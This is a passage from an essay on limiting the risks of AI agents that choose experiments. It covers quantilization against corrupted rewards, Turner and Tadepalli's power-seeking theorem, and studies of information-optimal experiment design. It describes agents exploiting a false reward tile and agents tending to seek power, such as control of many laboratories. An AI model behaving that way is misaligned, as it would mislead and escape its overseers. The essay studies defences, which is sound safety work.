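Drawing at random from the top-scoring programmes gives no protection if they all score well for the same bad reason. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that observe a false reward in some states of the world. If one state has an inflated reward and there are many ways to reach and leave it, most of the top-scoring policies may earn their reward there, and a random draw will probably pick one of them. A faulty instrument that gives exciting results could have this effect in research, because many different programmes might use it.

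Everitt and colleagues' solution uses information about where each policy's reward comes from. Their agent assigns each candidate policy a set of states that supply its reward, with no overlap between the sets. It then draws a state at random and follows the policy that the state belongs to. A policy that depends on a single state is therefore less likely to be chosen than one that collects reward in 20 states. They offer this agent only as theory, because it needs far too much data and computation.

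They tested a simpler version on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but really gave nothing. Between one and four goal tiles gave a real reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The quantilizing agent wandered until it had visited every tile, drew one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stayed there. Here δ is a minimum observed reward, rather than a fixed top fraction. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

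| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, with 10% random moves | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with the exponential rule | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the false tile, and random moves didn't help. The quantilizing agents did much better when good tiles outnumbered the false one. With four goal tiles, picking evenly among the tiles should give 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on average, which is close to what they achieved. With one goal tile, the agents with stricter thresholds did badly.

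Everitt and colleagues also prove a limit on the agent's average loss compared with the best policy. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and if *c* is the share of states with a false reward, the loss is at most

1 − (1 − √*c*)²

With *c* = 0.001, this is about 0.06. The proof assumes that high rewards are common, that the agent can stay in any state, and that it can never fall into a trap. The paper also shows that, without some assumption about which rewards are false, no agent can reduce the worst-case loss below half its largest possible value.

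The assumption about traps rules out the experiments that matter most here. The agent visits every tile, including the false one, before it starts to quantilize. A research agent that tried every available experiment once would already have caused any disaster it was supposed to avoid. The agent also draws a tile only once. If it drew again each day for 50 days, with four goal tiles and one false one, its average reward would stay the same, but it would almost certainly land on the false tile at least once. This does little harm on the grid, where the agent can walk away.

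### Where a base distribution could come from

Every guarantee so far starts from a trusted distribution over experiments. Designers could build one from records of past experiments, proposals that scientists write for the purpose, or a model that imitates either. *When to use quantilization*, a post that discusses the theory behind Carey's tests, explains that such a distribution works only if people rarely commit the kinds of failure they forget to include in the score.

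Human practice may meet this standard only because people work slowly. If one protocol in 10,000 is disastrous, a laboratory that runs 20 a year can expect to go centuries without a disaster. An AI system that runs 10,000 protocols has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster, even if it chooses them exactly as the laboratory does and ignores the score. Designers could lower the base rate by keeping only records of experiments that passed an ethics review and did no known harm, but this would not remove experiments whose harms take decades to appear.

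A long programme also takes the agent beyond those records. After 20 experiments that scientists seldom run, the agent has a set of results that no scientist has ever worked from. The model's prediction of what scientists would do next is then a guess, and the agent's guarantee applies only to that guess.

Quantilizing also works less well if useful experiments are rare. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is useful and one in 10,000 is disastrous. With *q* = 0.1, the agent runs a useful experiment at most 1% of the time. To run useful ones every time, it would need *q* = 0.001, and it could then run a disastrous one up to 10% of the time. *When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizing is worthwhile only if some options are fairly common among people's choices and much better than average. Otherwise, imitating people is safest.

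Unplanned benefits weaken the guarantee as well. If an experiment can be better than its score by up to *c*, Carey's version of the guarantee subtracts a further

(1/*q* − 1) × *c*

because the quantilizer may discard exactly those experiments. With *q* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.01, this is 0.09, the entire VOI of the 80%-accurate test in the two-drug example. For basic research, *c* could be much higher than that.

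For a fully general, autonomous task, *When to use quantilization* says it is unrealistic to put any limit on hidden benefits or hidden harms, so imitation is the only method with a guarantee. Quantilizing might still suit narrower tasks where doing slightly better than a person is enough, but the post leaves that as an open empirical question.

### The tendency to seek power

Human proposals have one clear advantage over a neutral base distribution. An earlier theorem showed that optimal agents tend to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends it to many other kinds of agents, including satisficers, agents that take the best of *k* random options, agents that follow the exponential rule, quantilizers, and even agents that minimize utility.

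Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximizer survives under the four that give the cherry or the apple a utility of 10. "Power" here means keeping options open, which the player can do only by surviving.

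The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes, A, with a larger set, B, that contains *n* copies of A. A copy is a set of outcomes that can swap places with A without changing the full list of options. For any utility function, at least *n* times as many ways of reassigning its values to the outcomes make the agent favour B as make it favour A. For quantilizers, the theorem also requires a base distribution that gives every option in the list the same probability.

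The Pac-Man example is small enough to work out for quantilizers by hand.

| *q* | Orders in which survival is likelier | Ties | Orders in which death is likelier | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The average in the last column is the same for every *q* and equals the probability of survival under the base distribution. When *q* = 1, the agent ignores utility and still favours survival every time. This tendency therefore comes from the base distribution, which gives most of its probability to outcomes that keep options open.

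This is why the theorem is consistent with the limit of 1/*q*, which is 100 when *q* = 0.01. If 99% of the possible end states of a research programme involve control of a great many laboratories, a neutral base distribution gives those states a probability of 99%, and a cap of 100 times that doesn't limit it. If the base distribution is instead made up of human proposals, and one in 10,000 is a plan to gain such control, the quantilizer pursues such a plan at most 1% of the time for any utility function. The theorem doesn't apply to this second distribution, because its options aren't equally likely.

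How designers describe the options also matters. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. A base distribution over laboratory actions would rarely produce a network of robotic laboratories, but a base distribution over possible results of a research programme might often produce one.

The theorem is about most ways of reassigning utilities, but people don't pick utility functions at random, so it doesn't give the probability that a real agent will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli also don't yet see how to apply their results to partly observable environments with infinitely many states, which include most real research settings. But they expect the tendency to seek power to strengthen as agents get better at exploring. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an algorithm that can't find its way out of the first room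 stays there whatever its reward, while one that explores well can pursue the many more outcomes outside.

### The cost in extra experiments

Recent studies give some idea of how much an agent loses by not choosing the best experiment. In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how a simulated learner makes decisions by watching it choose repeatedly between options. Each experiment is a table that sets which choices earn a reward on each trial. Their system trains a group of small neural networks as rival theories of the learner, then looks for the table on which their predictions differ most, as an approximation to EIG. Starting from each of 128 random tables, it flips one entry at a time and keeps each change that increases the difference. It then runs the best table it found.

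After 100 experiments, the system identified the learner's correct structure in all eight runs, for both learning algorithms tested. With random tables, it took 1,000 experiments to do as well. For one of the algorithms, 100 chosen experiments did about as well as 500 random ones at matching the model's internal states to the learner's. Overall, choosing the experiments reduced the number needed by a factor of five to ten.

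Éltető and colleagues also tried a standard method from neuroscience, in which the odds of a reward drift at random. This resembles sampling from a base distribution of expert designs with *q* = 1. The standard method needed 1,000 experiments to recover the structure of one algorithm reliably, and never did so for the other. The tables that their system designed looked quite different from the ones researchers use, so a quantilizer based on human practice might almost never run them.

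In *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), the experiments are questions that a language model asks in Twenty Questions to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing. The model lists possible answers that fit what it knows so far, proposes several questions, and asks the one with the highest EIG. Across six models, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model for a question. The table gives the success rates for GPT-4o, one of the six.

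| How GPT-4o picks its question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one when prompted | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Judges which candidate is most informative | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Takes the candidate whose answer is hardest to predict | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Takes the candidate with the highest EIG | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The methods in the lower three rows keep track of possible answers in the same way, so the gaps between them come mainly from how the model chooses questions. Two of these methods maximize a score, yet they still differ by up to 22 points. A question can be useless even if its answer is unpredictable. For example, asking whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal doesn't help identify them, because knowing who the celebrity is wouldn't settle the answer. EIG gives such a question almost no value.

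Maximizing EIG also works badly when a model's beliefs are poor. When Choudhury and colleagues let the models use their raw beliefs, without removing possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out, success rates fell below those of simple prompting in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and category.

The method is also fairly mild, because the model proposes the candidates itself. Choosing from a batch of *M* candidates can make a question at most *M* times as likely to be asked as picking from the batch at random would. With five candidates, that is at most 2.3 bits of selection per question. A small batch may therefore give much of the benefit of optimizing, at least for questions, where a language model already proposes sensible options.

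*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 language models could discover the laws of 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. In each round, the model places test particles and watches how they move. In another version, the computer chooses the starting conditions at random, but the model still analyses the results. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models tested, did better when they chose their own experiments, but choosing made little difference for the open-source models. Claude kept improving as its budget rose from 2 rounds to 16, while GPT-5.5's pass rate and explanations improved little beyond 4 rounds.

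If this pattern holds more widely, weak agents lose little by randomizing, and capable agents lose more. Developers would then have the strongest reason to drop randomizing for the agents that most need it. But Éltető and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random experiments beat chosen ones because the models that guided the choice were wrong.

None of the three studies tested a quantilizer. How much a quantilizer would lose depends on how usefulness varies among experiments in the base distribution. The next table compares two made-up cases. In both, a typical experiment gives 0.1 bits, and the agent chooses each experiment from a new batch of 1,000 candidates until it has 10 bits in total. In the first case, the gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 bits. In the second, one candidate in each batch gives 1 bit and the rest give 0.1.

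| Rule | Experiments needed, bell curve | Experiments needed, one exceptional candidate | Highest risk per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 99 | 0.01% |
| Quantilize, *q* = 0.1 | 66 | 92 | 0.1% |
| Quantilize, *q* = 0.01 | 56 | 53 | 1% |
| Maximize | 51 | 10 | 10% |

Quantilizing with *q* = 0.1 achieves most of the possible saving with the bell curve, but almost none with one exceptional candidate. In the second case, even *q* = 0.01 takes five times as many experiments as maximizing. The tenfold saving in the study of simulated learners suggests that carefully constructed experiments can be more like this second case.

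The last column assumes, as before, that one proposal in 10,000 is disastrous and that the score favours it as much as possible. Even the maximizer's risk is only about 10%, because about nine batches in ten contain no disastrous proposal. For a quantilizer, the highest possible risk over a whole programme is roughly

number of experiments × base risk / *q*

With the bell curve, this is about 1% for random experiments and 7% for *q* = 0.1. Quantilizing lowers this worst-case risk only if it reduces the number of experiments by more than a factor of 1/*q*. If it can reduce the number by at most a factor of ten, no *q* below 0.1 can lower the risk.

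The comparison reverses if the score is unrelated to the harm. Each experiment the quantilizer picks is then only as risky as a random one, and the quantilizer needs fewer experiments, so the programme as a whole is safer. Safety therefore depends as much on whether informative experiments tend to be harmful as on the choice of *q*.

### A test of the trade-off

Researchers could measure both sides of this trade-off in a simulation like the physics worlds. They would collect experiments that physicists propose for those worlds and train a model on them to serve as the base distribution. They would then add two hazards that the score ignores: a rare arrangement of particles that immediately destroys part of the world, and a sequence of five harmless-looking experiments that together do the same. The hazards would be highly informative in some worlds and reveal nothing in others.

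Each agent would work until it could predict the world's behaviour to a set accuracy. If every agent ran the same number of experiments instead, the comparison would miss the extra risk of a longer programme. Some agents would quantilize each experiment and others whole programmes, with *q* ranging from 1 down to 0.001, and another agent would maximize EIG. The researchers would record how many experiments each agent needed and how often it triggered a hazard.

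To be 95% confident that an agent triggers a hazard in fewer than 1% of programmes, researchers would need about 300 runs without a single hazard, many more than the eight or ten per method in the study of simulated learners. If the number of experiments needed stopped falling at around *q* = 0.1 and hazards stayed rare, mild selection would slow research only a little. If the number kept falling up to the maximizer, designers would have to accept much slower research or rely on approval and certified safe sets to stop the hazardous experiments that the quantilizer still selects.
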